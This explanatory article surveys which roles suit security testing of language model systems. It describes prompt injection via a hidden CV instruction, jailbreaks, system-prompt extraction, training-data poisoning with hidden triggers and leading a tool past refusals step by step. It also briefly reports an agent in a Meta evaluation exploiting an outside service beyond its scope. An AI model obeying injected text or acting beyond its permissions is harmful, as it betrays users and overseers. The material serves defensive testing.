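# Which professional roles are suited to testing the security of language model systems

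## What is a language model system, and what does testing its security involve?

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next and adding one. Chatbots, coding assistants and tools that summarise email all depend on one. To do useful work, the model needs other components, such as written instructions, a store of documents, links to other programs and a user interface. Together, the model and these components make up a language model system. Security testers attack the system with its owner's permission and report what a hostile person could have done.

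Companies have paid people to test their computer security by trying to break in for decades, and much of that skill applies to AI systems because they are still software. But an attacker can also manipulate a language model system by writing ordinary sentences, and some of its failures look more like bad advice than a break-in. Security staff, machine learning engineers, software testers and specialists such as physicians can therefore all contribute to the testing.

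### The parts of a system, and what an attacker wants from each

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiting tool in which a model scores each candidate's CV against an employer's requirements. Suppose the employer has also connected the tool to email and to a database of past applications.

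| Part | What it does in the recruiting tool | What an attacker could want |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the scores and drafts the letters | A copy of the model, personal data it memorised in training, or a hidden trigger planted during training |
| System instructions | State the task, in text that the software places ahead of all other input | To read them, since they can be trade secrets, or to override them |
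| Retrieval | Fetches CVs and past decisions and adds them to the model's input | Other candidates' data, or a place to plant a document |
| Tools | Turn the model's output into actions, such as sending an email | Control over those actions |
| Permissions | Limit which records and tools the system can reach, and for whom | Access that the attacker lacks alone |
| User interface | Takes in the recruiter's requests and displays the output | A way to run code in the recruiter's browser or to carry data out |
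| Hosting | Supplies the servers, networks and third-party code | Stored data, passwords, or an outage |

Engineers call the system an agent when its software feeds the result of each action back to the model and the model's output determines the next action.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), classifies attackers' aims in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. An attacker may want to stop a system from working, make it produce results that serve the attacker, or take private information from it. For systems that generate text and images, NIST adds a fourth aim, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce. Some of these attacks take little effort. NIST cites research that used a small, fixed set of questions to recover more than 60 per cent of the system instructions for certain models.

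The harm an attack can do depends largely on the system's permissions. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. A manipulated CV wins somebody an undeserved interview if the recruiting tool can only assign scores, but it could leak every application if the tool can also read them all and send email.

These parts rarely belong to one organisation. A developer trains the model, and a deployer, here the employer or its software supplier, builds it into a product. According to NIST, weaknesses in a widely used model can affect every product built on it, and each product adds weaknesses of its own. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) orders attacks by how much access to the system they require. Anybody can type into the application, but tampering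 with the training process is more likely to be the work of an insider or an intelligence agency.

### Penetration tests, red teams and AI red teaming

A penetration test is an authorised attempt, within an agreed scope and time, to find and exploit as many of a system's weaknesses as possible. Several of the seven official definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* glossary entry mention the constraints under which testers work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page, on the US government's control for such tests, names those constraints as time, resources and skills. It also lists network, operating system or application security as the expertise a team should have, but does not list machine learning.

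A cyber red team imitates a particular adversary pursuing a goal, and so tests an organisation's defences as a whole, including the staff who ought to notice an intrusion. According to NIST's *red team* entry, the team should also show the defenders what works, and under its *red team exercise* entry, the exercise assesses the organisation as well as its information system. A penetration tester hired for the recruiting tool would try to list every flaw in it, whereas a red team might try to reach the payroll records and would attack the recruiting tool only if it offered a way in.

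Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency took up the idea in the 1980s to test the security of classified systems, and commercial cybersecurity followed.

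AI developers then borrowed the term "red teaming" from cybersecurity, and its meaning became looser. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes challenges that ranged from getting a model to give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem to getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. It reports that some experts think this kind of prompting is more like stress testing than cyber red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues also object that many AI companies bring in testers after building a product, whereas red teams once questioned a plan before anyone carried it out.

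AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model or system, but official definitions disagree about what testers should look for. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry mentions only "flaws and vulnerabilities". Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) repeats the wording of President Biden's executive order on AI, which counts harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws. Microsoft includes both security vulnerabilities and safety risks, and insists on testing whole systems as well as models. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), classes the activity as a branch of software testing and assigns it to third parties. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's claim to have "red-teamed" its product unless the supplier says which definition it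 used.

Security testers constantly encounter two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the people who built or use the system. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or message that the model processes. The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people keep confusing the two terms. The confusion matters because the attacks have different victims. A recruiter who coaxes the tool into drafting a threatening letter has jailbroken it. A candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application has carried out an indirect prompt injection that deceives the recruiter, although the CV contains nothing a developer would train a model to refuse.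 An attacker can also combine the two by planting a jailbreak in a document.

### Three objects of testing

People who say they test the security of a language model system may be examining any of three things.

The software surrounding the recruiting tool's model includes a login page, a database and third-party code, each of which can contain the flaws found in any web application. For example, a bug might let one candidate open another's file without involving the model.

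*The model's behaviour under attack.* The software may work exactly as its programmers intended, and the attacker succeeds through what the model does with hostile text, such as the CV with the hidden line. The distinction between these attacks and attacks on the surrounding software is not always clear. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, class planted documents as attacks on infrastructure because the attacker tampers with a knowledge base, although the model's behaviour causes the damage.

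The tool's outputs can also do harm. It might score older applicants lower, or draft a rejection letter that breaks employment law. Verma and colleagues note that harmful behaviour can arise without malicious intent, and that an output that helps in one setting can do harm in another. For example, an invented detail may please a novelist but mislead a patient. To recognise these failures, a tester has to know the field in which people will use the output.

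"Security" often covers only the software and the behaviour under attack. The profession traditionally defines its subject as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system, and assumes an adversary. A biased score can occur without an attacker and without breaching any of these three properties. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, divides the work along this line. Security red teaming covers attacks on the three properties and typically needs people with a security background. Content-based red teaming covers unwanted outputs and typically needs ethics staff, lawyers or other specialists to judge what the testers find. Some of the people behind *Defining LLM Red Teaming* also worked on an interview study of practitioners by Inie and co-authors.

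Jailbreaks can fall under either content testing or security testing. NVIDIA lists them under content testing, while NIST treats circumventing an owner's restrictions as an attack in its own right and so includes jailbreaks in a security catalogue. Both positions are defensible, because getting past the restriction takes an attacker's skill and deciding whether the resulting text is dangerous may take a chemist. If an organisation adopts either scheme without noticing the overlap, its two teams could easily each leave jailbreaks to the other.

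Verma and colleagues say that effective red teaming must cover the entire application, but their survey excludes conventional software exploits. Majumdar and colleagues think the field as a whole pays too much attention to models and too little to the systems around them.

### How the work differs from ordinary software testing

*The same input can give different outputs.* In a conventional software test, the tester supplies a fixed input, compares the result with the expected one and records a pass or a failure. Most language model systems choose each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so a question that is refused now may get a full answer a minute later. One failure is enough to show that the failure is possible, as NVIDIA points out, but one pass shows much less, and how many repetitions would make it convincing is a question of statistics. The conventional method would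 be inadequate even with the randomness turned down, because an attacker can reword a request without limit. NVIDIA likewise treats a poor score on a public set of attack prompts as evidence of weakness but does not treat a perfect score as evidence of security, because the developer may have trained the model on those prompts. NIST adds that evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, money or luck than the testers could exploit.

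*Instructions and data arrive in the same text.* Security professionals know an older version of this problem, called SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and an attacker enters a piece of it where a website expects a name or an address, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that the text never runs as a command. Language models have no equivalent. The employer's instructions, the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Software can label the segments, but the labels have only a weak effect. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source of a passage from how it sounds and not from its label. A sentence in a web page that reads like a user's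 request can therefore affect the model as if the user had written it.

NIST likens this flaw to the one behind SQL injection. David C agrees about the cause but calls the comparison dangerous, because the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to language models. He reports that many colleagues with experience in web security assume that it does. For a tester, this means that every document, page and message the system takes in is a possible entry point for an attack, including those that no user typed.

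*Many weaknesses have no complete fix.* When a penetration tester reports an SQL injection, a programmer can usually close the hole, and a second test can confirm the repair. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection this way. Developers can train a model to give priority to its proper instructions, mark off untrusted text or filter known attacks, and he grants that some of these measures make an attack harder. He trusts filters for known phrases least, since attackers can always find another wording. NIST likewise concludes that current defences do not fully protect against every technique, and suggests designing systems on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed. Neither claims to have proved that prompt injection cannot be fixed. But David C's argument rests on how language models process text, so a better score from a newer model would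 not be enough to refute it.

Fixing a vulnerability often means removing a permission, requiring human approval before an action, or deciding that a language model does not suit the task. The tester therefore has to explain what an attacker could reach once the model has failed, and whoever receives the report needs the authority to redesign the product or accept the remaining risk.

The recruiting tool could have a broken login page, a model that follows planted text, and scores that disadvantage older applicants, all at once. Which existing job covers each problem, and does any single job cover them all?

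## What can penetration testers and cyber red teamers test, and what do they miss?

An employer that wanted its recruiting tool tested would probably call a penetration tester first. Penetration testers have contracts, software and an established method for attacking other people's systems with permission. They regularly attack login pages and databases like the tool's, but most have less experience with language models.

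Hussein Bahmad, who manages penetration testers at the security firm NVISO, has described how far their usual methods apply to language model systems. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) opens with a chatbot whose one rule was never to reveal its system instructions. Its makers had tested it against known jailbreaks and were satisfied with the coverage. Two days after launch, a user extracted the instructions with a variation missing from the automated tests.

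Bahmad keeps much of the old method. Logins, input checks, output filters and rate limits behave predictably, so a tester can compare each result with the expected one. He drops the goal of covering every case, because nobody can list everything a user might type or a model might answer. He recommends that testers instead decide what the system must never do, then try to make it do that.

### An engagement, stage by stage

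The client and the testers start every engagement by signing rules of engagement, a written agreement on what the testers may attack, how, when, and whom they tell if something goes wrong. For a website, the scope can be a list of addresses. The recruiting tool's boundaries are harder to draw because hostile text can arrive through anything the model processes, and Bahmad's list of possible inputs includes logs, images, plugins and retrieved documents. The client and the testers therefore have to decide whether the testers may put a fake CV into the live database, where a recruiter could act on it, and whether the tool may send real email during the test. If the model runs on its developer's servers, they also have to check that the developer has agreed to the test, because the employer cannot give that permission on the developer's behalf.

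Agents complicate the scope further because they can exceed it even when the tester doesn't intend that. IBM, citing Reuters, describes a security evaluation for Meta in which a model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Researchers had given the models in these tests offensive goals and reduced their usual safeguards, so an ordinary product is less likely to behave this way. Still, the specialists on IBM's podcast advised companies to decide beforehand what an agent may do and access, and what should make it stop. Those limits also belong in the rules of engagement.

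Testers also have to choose what to spend their time on. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on tests at Microsoft, recommends starting from the possible damage and working backwards to the attacks that might cause it. The same model may help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, and the second use deserves more of the testers' time. The choice of tests also depends on what the model can do. Some attacks hide an instruction in an encoding, and trying them on a small model that cannot decode it would be a waste of time.

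In reconnaissance, testers prepare for an attack by collecting information such as software versions, network addresses and staff names. They can do all of this for a language model system too. For the recruiting tool, they would also want to know which model it uses, which documents it retrieves and which tools it can operate. Sometimes they can get this information from the system itself. In one Microsoft operation, testers learned the names of the application's internal functions by using prompt injections in a language with little text available for training. Because models make things up, testers have to confirm such answers by other means.

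Penetration testers automate part of their work with scanners, which check servers for open services and known flaws. These work as well on an AI company's servers as on any others. Scanners for language models send collections of attack prompts and classify the replies. In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), Joe Brinkley, the company's research director, argues that tools which send one prompt at a time cannot find flaws that take a conversation to exploit. He cites a survey in which 78 per cent of security teams said that automated tools had missed something critical. Cobalt sells penetration tests, so it profits if clients conclude that they need human testers, and Brinkley's argument covers only scanners that send single prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues use PyRIT, Microsoft's free testing software, to automate attacks over several turns. They also use it to repeat an attack many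 times and estimate how often it succeeds, which would be hard to do by hand.

Next, the testers work out which of these results are real weaknesses and what they could lead to. In conventional software, they can often trace a flaw to a line of code or match a component against a public list of known vulnerabilities. They can't trace a model's behaviour to a line of code. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest assuming that a model which takes in untrusted text can produce any output, and that it will disclose any private information in its input. The tester can then examine what the model's output could trigger without having to work out how the model produced it. This is mostly a question of permissions, which penetration testers are good at assessing.

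Exploitation means proving that the weakness does harm. The Microsoft testers who had learned the function names planted text that made the model write a script calling those functions, then ran the script and extracted users' private data. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) gives smaller examples. A financial company's fraud detection system disclosed fragments of personal data and the names of database tables after testers tried one prompt after another. A tool for analysing financial data refused direct requests for restricted information, but a tester got past the refusals by leading it through intermediate steps. In another test, which was almost entirely conventional, testers sent increasingly demanding requests until legitimate users could hardly use the service, and Cobalt recommended limiting requests.

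None of these attacks needed advanced mathematics. Much academic work on attacking models uses gradients, which are calculated from the model's internals and show how to change an input to get a chosen output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work just as well, and most commercial systems do not give outsiders the access needed to calculate gradients. A penetration tester who writes clearly and is willing to try forty versions of a sentence can therefore do much of this testing.

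A penetration test report normally gives the steps to reproduce each finding, a severity rating and a recommended fix. For a language model system, it should also record the exact model and settings, the whole conversation, and how many attempts failed before one succeeded. The test date matters more than usual because the developer may replace the model a week later. In a survey publicised in a press release (Business Wire, 2026), one in five respondents said that penetration test reports lack the detail needed to understand the risk or set priorities. The press release also says that generalist testers often lack the expertise to test AI systems.

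### What each security job is good at

"Security tester" covers several jobs, and they suit different parts of the recruiting tool.

| Job | Main strength | What this person could do with the recruiting tool | What this person tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester | Finds many flaws in an agreed target in limited time | Open another candidate's file, or get a planted CV to trigger an email | Anything outside the scope or the schedule |
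| Cyber red teamer | Pursues one goal through a whole organisation | Use the tool as a route to the payroll records and see whether anybody notices | Flaws that do not help to reach the goal |
| Application security engineer | Reviews designs and code while a product is under construction | Remove the tool's permission to send email before launch | Behaviour that appears only when the model runs |
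| Bug bounty hunter | Brings persistence and unusual ideas, for a payment per valid flaw | Find a wording that no employee thought of | Flaws that pay badly, and systems closed to the public |
| Social engineering specialist | Deceives people into giving access or information | Get a recruiter to approve a harmful action that the tool proposes | Flaws in the software |

Cyber red teamers have the widest view. *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) describes red teamers' work using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real attackers have done, from stealing passwords to moving between machines and carrying data out. Few tests besides theirs would show whether anyone at the employer monitors what the recruiting tool does with its permissions. Attacks on the tool are hard to detect because, as Bahmad notes, a prompt injection often looks like legitimate input.

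Application security engineers rarely appear in accounts of AI red teaming, even though they build many of the useful defences. In CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026), Adrian Furtuna, head of the testing company Pentest-Tools.com, recommends strict formats for the model's requests to tools, checks on its output before anything acts on it, human approval for risky operations and as few permissions as possible. An application security engineer can ask for all of these before there is a working product to attack, while a penetration tester who arrives in the final week can only recommend them when they cost more to add.

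A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. It suits prompt injection fairly well, since an injection can be worded in endless ways and a crowd will try more of them than a team of three. Bahmad, citing HackerOne, which runs a bug bounty platform, says that valid reports of prompt injection on such platforms rose by 540 per cent in 2025. The size of that rise is hard to judge without the starting number, and some of it presumably came from companies opening more AI products to bounty hunters. Cobalt prefers structured penetration tests because they show clients how serious a flaw is, although it competes with bounty programmes for the same budgets.

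Social engineering specialists deceive people through phone calls and emails. Some of this work resembles attacking a model, as when the tester led the financial tool past its refusals step by step, and Brinkley says such work takes "adversarial psychology". But a model may yield to a strange string of text that would fool no person, and it does not get embarrassed or hurried as a receptionist does. The specialists are more certain to be useful in testing the people around the system. If the employer relies on a recruiter to approve every email as a defence against prompt injection, someone should test whether the recruiter reads the emails before approving them.

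### The video application with an outdated component

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a case in which Microsoft's testers found a vulnerability that had little to do with the AI. An application that used generative AI to process video was open to server-side request forgery because it ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used free program for handling video and audio.

In this kind of attack, an outsider gets a server to send a request on the outsider's behalf. A company's internal services often block connections from the internet but accept them from the company's own machines. If one of those machines will fetch any address a user supplies, the user can reach internal services that block direct connections. Video software could plausibly have this flaw because some video files are only playlists, which specify where the program should fetch the pieces of the film.

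The testers scanned the services behind the application, prepared a malicious playlist, uploaded it and watched the replies for details of internal resources. An attacker could have used the flaw to gain access that ordinary users should not have. The application's owners updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation should also limit the damage from any similar flaw found in FFmpeg later.

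A conventional penetration tester would have had a good chance of finding this. Penetration testers routinely look for outdated components and attack any form that accepts uploaded files, and server-side request forgery has its own entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The attack does not depend on a model's choice of words, so it should work the same way each time. A language model expert who tested the application only by typing prompts would have missed it.

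But conventional testers also miss conventional flaws. A tester quoted on the SANS Institute's page for a course on testing AI systems says his team has returned to systems that a skilled colleague tested the year before. With an AI agent searching the source code under human supervision, the team now commonly finds five critical flaws on the first day, and he stresses that they are not exotic. The page is promotional and the tester doesn't say how many systems this covers, but his account is a reason not to treat one clean test as proof that the ordinary software is secure.

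Other flaws need a security tester who also knows how language model products behave. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research by Weiss and co-authors on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, which showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of the tokens. The flaw was not in the model, and the remedy was to transmit the data more securely. But a tester would be unlikely to look for it without knowing that a model produces its answer token by token.

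### What Cobalt's tests found, and what clients fixed

One case shows that such flaws occur in AI products, but not how often. The most detailed figures come from Cobalt's tests, which the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyses. Its *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Its *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) allows a comparison with the year before.

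| Result of Cobalt's penetration tests | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| AI and language model findings with a high-risk rating | 32% | 32% |
| Findings of all kinds with a high-risk rating | 13% | 12% |
| High-risk AI and language model findings that clients fixed | 21% | 38% |

Press accounts of the 2026 edition differ. CSO Online gives 13 per cent for findings of all kinds, which is the previous year's figure, and ReversingLabs says clients fixed 32 per cent of high-risk AI findings. Cobalt's announcement, *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, gives the same figures as Cyentia, which are 32, 12 and 38 per cent.

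Cobalt sells these tests, and its clients are not a random sample of organisations with AI products. They chose to pay for a test, perhaps because they are careful or because something worried them. The 32 per cent is a share of findings, not of systems. If testers record fewer trivial faults in AI products than in websites, the share of serious ones rises even if the products are no worse. CyberCX, which also sells tests, counts tests rather than findings. It reports severe findings in half of its tests of AI systems, about double its rate for web applications. The gap is therefore less likely to come only from how Cobalt counts, though CyberCX has the same commercial interest.

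The unchanged 32 per cent is weaker evidence than Brinkley claims that the problem is more than temporary. The 2025 figure came from AI tests since 2022 and the 2026 figure from five years of tests, so many of the same findings probably appear in both. The fix rate rose from 21 to 38 per cent, and if the two sets overlap, the change among recent findings may be larger than that. Even so, clients fixed less than 40 per cent of the high-risk AI findings, compared with 77 per cent of those in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Cobalt's claim that two AI flaws stay open for every one fixed is slightly overstated, since its own fix rate of 38.4 per cent means about 1.6 stay open for every one fixed.

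Among the flaws that clients did fix, the typical time to fix a high-risk AI finding also rose, from 19 days to 36. Brinkley says this is because clients used to fix only the easy ones and have now started on those that need a design change or a supplier's help. That is plausible, but the numbers would look the same if clients were finally closing a backlog of old findings.

The kinds of flaw matter most for deciding whom to hire. In Cobalt's 2024 AI tests, the most common finding was SQL injection, at 19.4 per cent. Next came inadequate checking of the model's output (14.5 per cent), prompt injection (11.5 per cent) and stored cross-site scripting (9.7 per cent), an old web flaw that lets an attacker leave code on a page for other visitors' browsers to run. In Brinkley's 2026 account, prompt injection is the most common, at 37.6 per cent. His list includes only flaws specific to language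 models, and they add up to less than 60 per cent, so conventional flaws may well make up part of the remainder. It is unclear how much of the increase in prompt injection's share comes from changes in the products and how much from what testers have learned to look for.

The totals behind these percentages also look small. The 2024 figures would fit a total of 165 findings and the 2026 figures about 400, although larger totals are possible. If the totals are that small, the 50 per cent severity that Brinkley gives for the rarest flaws, such as model theft, could be based on two findings.

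Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) advises companies to treat AI testing as a distinct discipline and warns that adding it to an existing web testing programme "misses the attack surface entirely". Cobalt's own 2024 results support a milder conclusion. A good web tester would have recognised at least two of the four most common flaws in those results, and could have learned without much trouble to find a third, misplaced trust in model output.

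### Where a security background runs out

Some failures of language model systems are hard to reproduce. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that traditional vulnerabilities are usually reproducible and explainable, whereas a tester who gets a harmful reply from a model often cannot say how likely it was or which other prompts would produce it. They are writing about harmful content, but prompt injection has the same problem because the model still chooses tokens partly at random. Suppose a planted CV fools the recruiting tool one time in twenty. A programmer who tries it three times has an 86 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong and may close the report as a mistake. An attacker who submits a hundred such CVs will almost certainly succeed at least once. Bahmad notes that testers can reduce the randomness by fixing the model's settings, which helps when they repeat an old test after a change.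 But the live product will usually run with other settings.

Severity ratings are also poorly suited to language model systems. Many testers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which produces a score out of ten from factors such as how difficult an attack is, what access it requires, and its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The scale has no obvious way to account for an attack that works one time in twenty, and no way to account for a system whose scores disadvantage older applicants while every component works as designed. Even the danger of prompt injection depends on the system's permissions, so the label alone gives little indication of severity. That may be why Cobalt's severity figure for prompt injection, its most common AI finding, is only 34.4 per cent.

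A tester may also report a real weakness that nobody knows how to repair. Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the low fix rate largely to flaws inside the models, which a client's security staff often cannot change. Furtuna puts more weight on habit, saying that programmers know what to do about SQL injection but often not about a chain of prompt injections, so they do nothing. Cobalt's 2025 report adds that companies in a hurry to launch accept the risk. These explanations call for different remedies, and Cobalt's figures do not show how much each contributes. The last two problems could be reduced without changing the models, and the rise in the fix rate from 21 to 38 per cent suggests that some improvement is possible.

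Retesting is awkward for the same reason. After a change to a model's instructions, a second test can show only that the original attack's wording no longer works. Bahmad warns that defences such as a second model that checks the first can open new routes of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They are more hopeful than David C, and expect prompt injection to be largely contained by better engineering, as happened with the buffer overflow, a memory flaw widespread in software in the early 2000s. Their comparison may be too optimistic, because programmers had ways to keep data within its allotted memory but have no equivalent way to keep a model from following instructions in the text it processes.

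Security testers can obtain outputs that they are not qualified to judge. In one of Cobalt's cases, testers prompted an AI tutor past its filters and made it discuss human reproduction, which they reported as inappropriate for the students. This showed that the filters failed, but the subject is an ordinary part of biology, and a teacher could better judge whether the text was harmful given the students' age and the lesson. In several operations, Bullwinkel and colleagues brought in subject experts to assess content that neither they nor another model could. They also point out that a harmful answer is probably worse when given to somebody who asked in good faith than to an attacker who worked for it. Security testers are trained to imitate attackers, so they may never test how the system answers questions asked in good faith.

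The remaining gap is in finding out how a model came to behave as it does. Bahmad says that tracing a failure to the training data, the model's internal numbers or the input can require specialised tools and several departments. For many tests this hardly matters, because an outside attacker would not have access to the training process either. It matters more when somebody may have tampered with the model before the deployer received it. In a survey reported in Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), 19 per cent of 450 security professionals said that their organisation had had an AI security incident. Of those, 41 per cent named data or model poisoning, meaning that an attacker had corrupted what the system learned from. That is only about 35 people, and some may have used the term loosely. But a penetration test would be a poor way to check their claim,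 because a tester typing into the finished product would have to guess the phrase that sets off a hidden trigger that an attacker had planted during training.

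## What do machine learning engineers and test engineers add?

A machine learning engineer who suspected a hidden trigger in the recruiting tool's model would ask which data the model learned from, who could have tampered with it, and whether an earlier version behaves differently before she started guessing phrases. A test engineer, who designs repeatable software tests and decides what counts as a pass, would ask how many CVs to submit before trusting the result. Security staff may not think to ask these questions. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), which describes a free scanner for language models, observes that many security teams lack experience of building, training and testing AI systems.

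### Attacks that depend on how a model learned

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the training text well. Several kinds of attack exploit this process or its results.

An attacker might poison the recruiting tool's training data by adding old applications in which every candidate who used an odd phrase got the job. The model would then score applications with that phrase highly and otherwise behave normally. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) distinguishes attacks on the huge text collections used in initial training from attacks on fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. It treats poisoning an agent's memory or document store as a separate category. An employer that rents its model cannot inspect the developer's text collection,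 but it controls its own documents and any hiring records it used for fine-tuning. An engineer can check who was able to edit those records, then retrain the model without the doubtful ones and see whether the scores change.

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to predict text they were trained on more confidently than similar text they weren't, so the attacker compares the model's confidence in one record with its confidence in others like it. If the employer fine-tuned the model on rejected applications, a successful attack would reveal that a named person had applied and been rejected. Choosing a fair comparison is the hard part, because any model will confidently predict a covering letter full of stock phrases, whether or not it was in the training data.

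Training data extraction goes further by getting the model to reproduce text it has memorised. The garak scanner has tests for this and for membership inference, and anybody who can install the program can run them. Interpreting the output takes more knowledge, because a model can invent a convincing telephone number as easily as leak a real one. An engineer with the fine-tuning records can search them for the number. To check for text from the developer's original training data, the employer would have to ask the developer.

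Model extraction means sending a model many inputs and training a copy on its answers. If the employer only rents the model, most of the loss falls on the developer. The employer has more to protect if it paid for expensive fine-tuning. In that case, an obvious defence is to limit the number of requests, and a penetration tester can check those limits.

Adversarial examples are inputs with small, calculated changes that make a model give a wrong answer, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels that a program mislabels. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) separates open-box attacks, which need the model's weights, from closed-box attacks, which need only its answers. Open-box methods can still threaten a rented model whose weights are hidden, because the paper cites research in which strings of text optimised against one language model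 also worked on models from other families. An attacker, or an engineer testing the recruiting tool, can therefore do the calculations on a freely available model and try the result on the tool.

A deployer that cannot see inside its model should therefore test its own documents and fine-tuning data, and could also try attack strings calculated on other models. It should raise the risk of poisoning in the original training data with the developer. If the employer has not fine-tuned anything, most of this work can wait until somebody has tried a simple attack, such as hiding an instruction in a CV, because Microsoft's testers found that simple attacks often work as well as calculated ones.

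Repeating a request is about the simplest attack possible. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open model from Meta. They increased the randomness of the model's output and tried each request 50 times, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88 per cent for the best method on the same model. Different programs judged success in the two studies, and some of the requests were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so neither figure shows how dangerous the model was. The figures do suggest that much of an elaborate jailbreak's apparent power can come from the number of tries.

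### How many tries are enough?

Suppose an attack works with probability p on each independent try. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it works at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
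| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

Testers often need to reason in the other direction, when they have seen no successes and want to know how high p could still be. If p were 1 per cent, 300 independent tries would all fail only about 5 per cent of the time. A tester who has seen 300 such failures can therefore put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on p, with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the number of tries gives approximately this limit, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tries without a success.

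Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on the system. If each malicious CV has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the tool, an attacker who can submit a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Where that could do serious damage, removing a permission takes less work than running 3,000 tests and does more good.

The calculation fails when the tries are not independent. If the 300 tries consist of ten differently worded attacks, each repeated 30 times, they provide good evidence about those ten wordings but little about an eleventh. Even if none of the ten succeeds, up to 26 per cent of similar wordings could still get through at least once in 30 tries. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack several times, with an empty chat history each time, and calculating a separate success rate for each attack,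 which also distinguishes an attack that works reliably from one that succeeded by chance.

An average success rate can hide the same problem. Suppose 100 harmful requests each succeed 1 per cent of the time, while in another set of 100, one always succeeds and the rest never do. Both sets average 1 per cent. After 100 tries at each request, about 63 in the first set will have succeeded at least once, but only one in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an experiment with two Llama 2 models. As they raised the randomness, the average success rate on a single try stayed near 20 per cent at all but the highest settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries kept rising.

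Published success rates can therefore be impossible to compare. In one paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new jailbreak method scored 89 per cent and an established one scored 31 per cent. The new method's score was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, while the established method's was based on a single answer. A request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

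A person, or more often another program, also has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time. A judging program that is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each could report failure rates of 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on them. Judging errors matter more when successes are rare. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time, and the judge catches 90 per cent of real successes but also flags 5 per cent of harmless answers, about 85 per cent of the answers it flags will be harmless. A judge that misses half of the real successes also doubles the upper limit on the attack's success rate after 300 attempts with no recorded success, from 1 per cent to 2.

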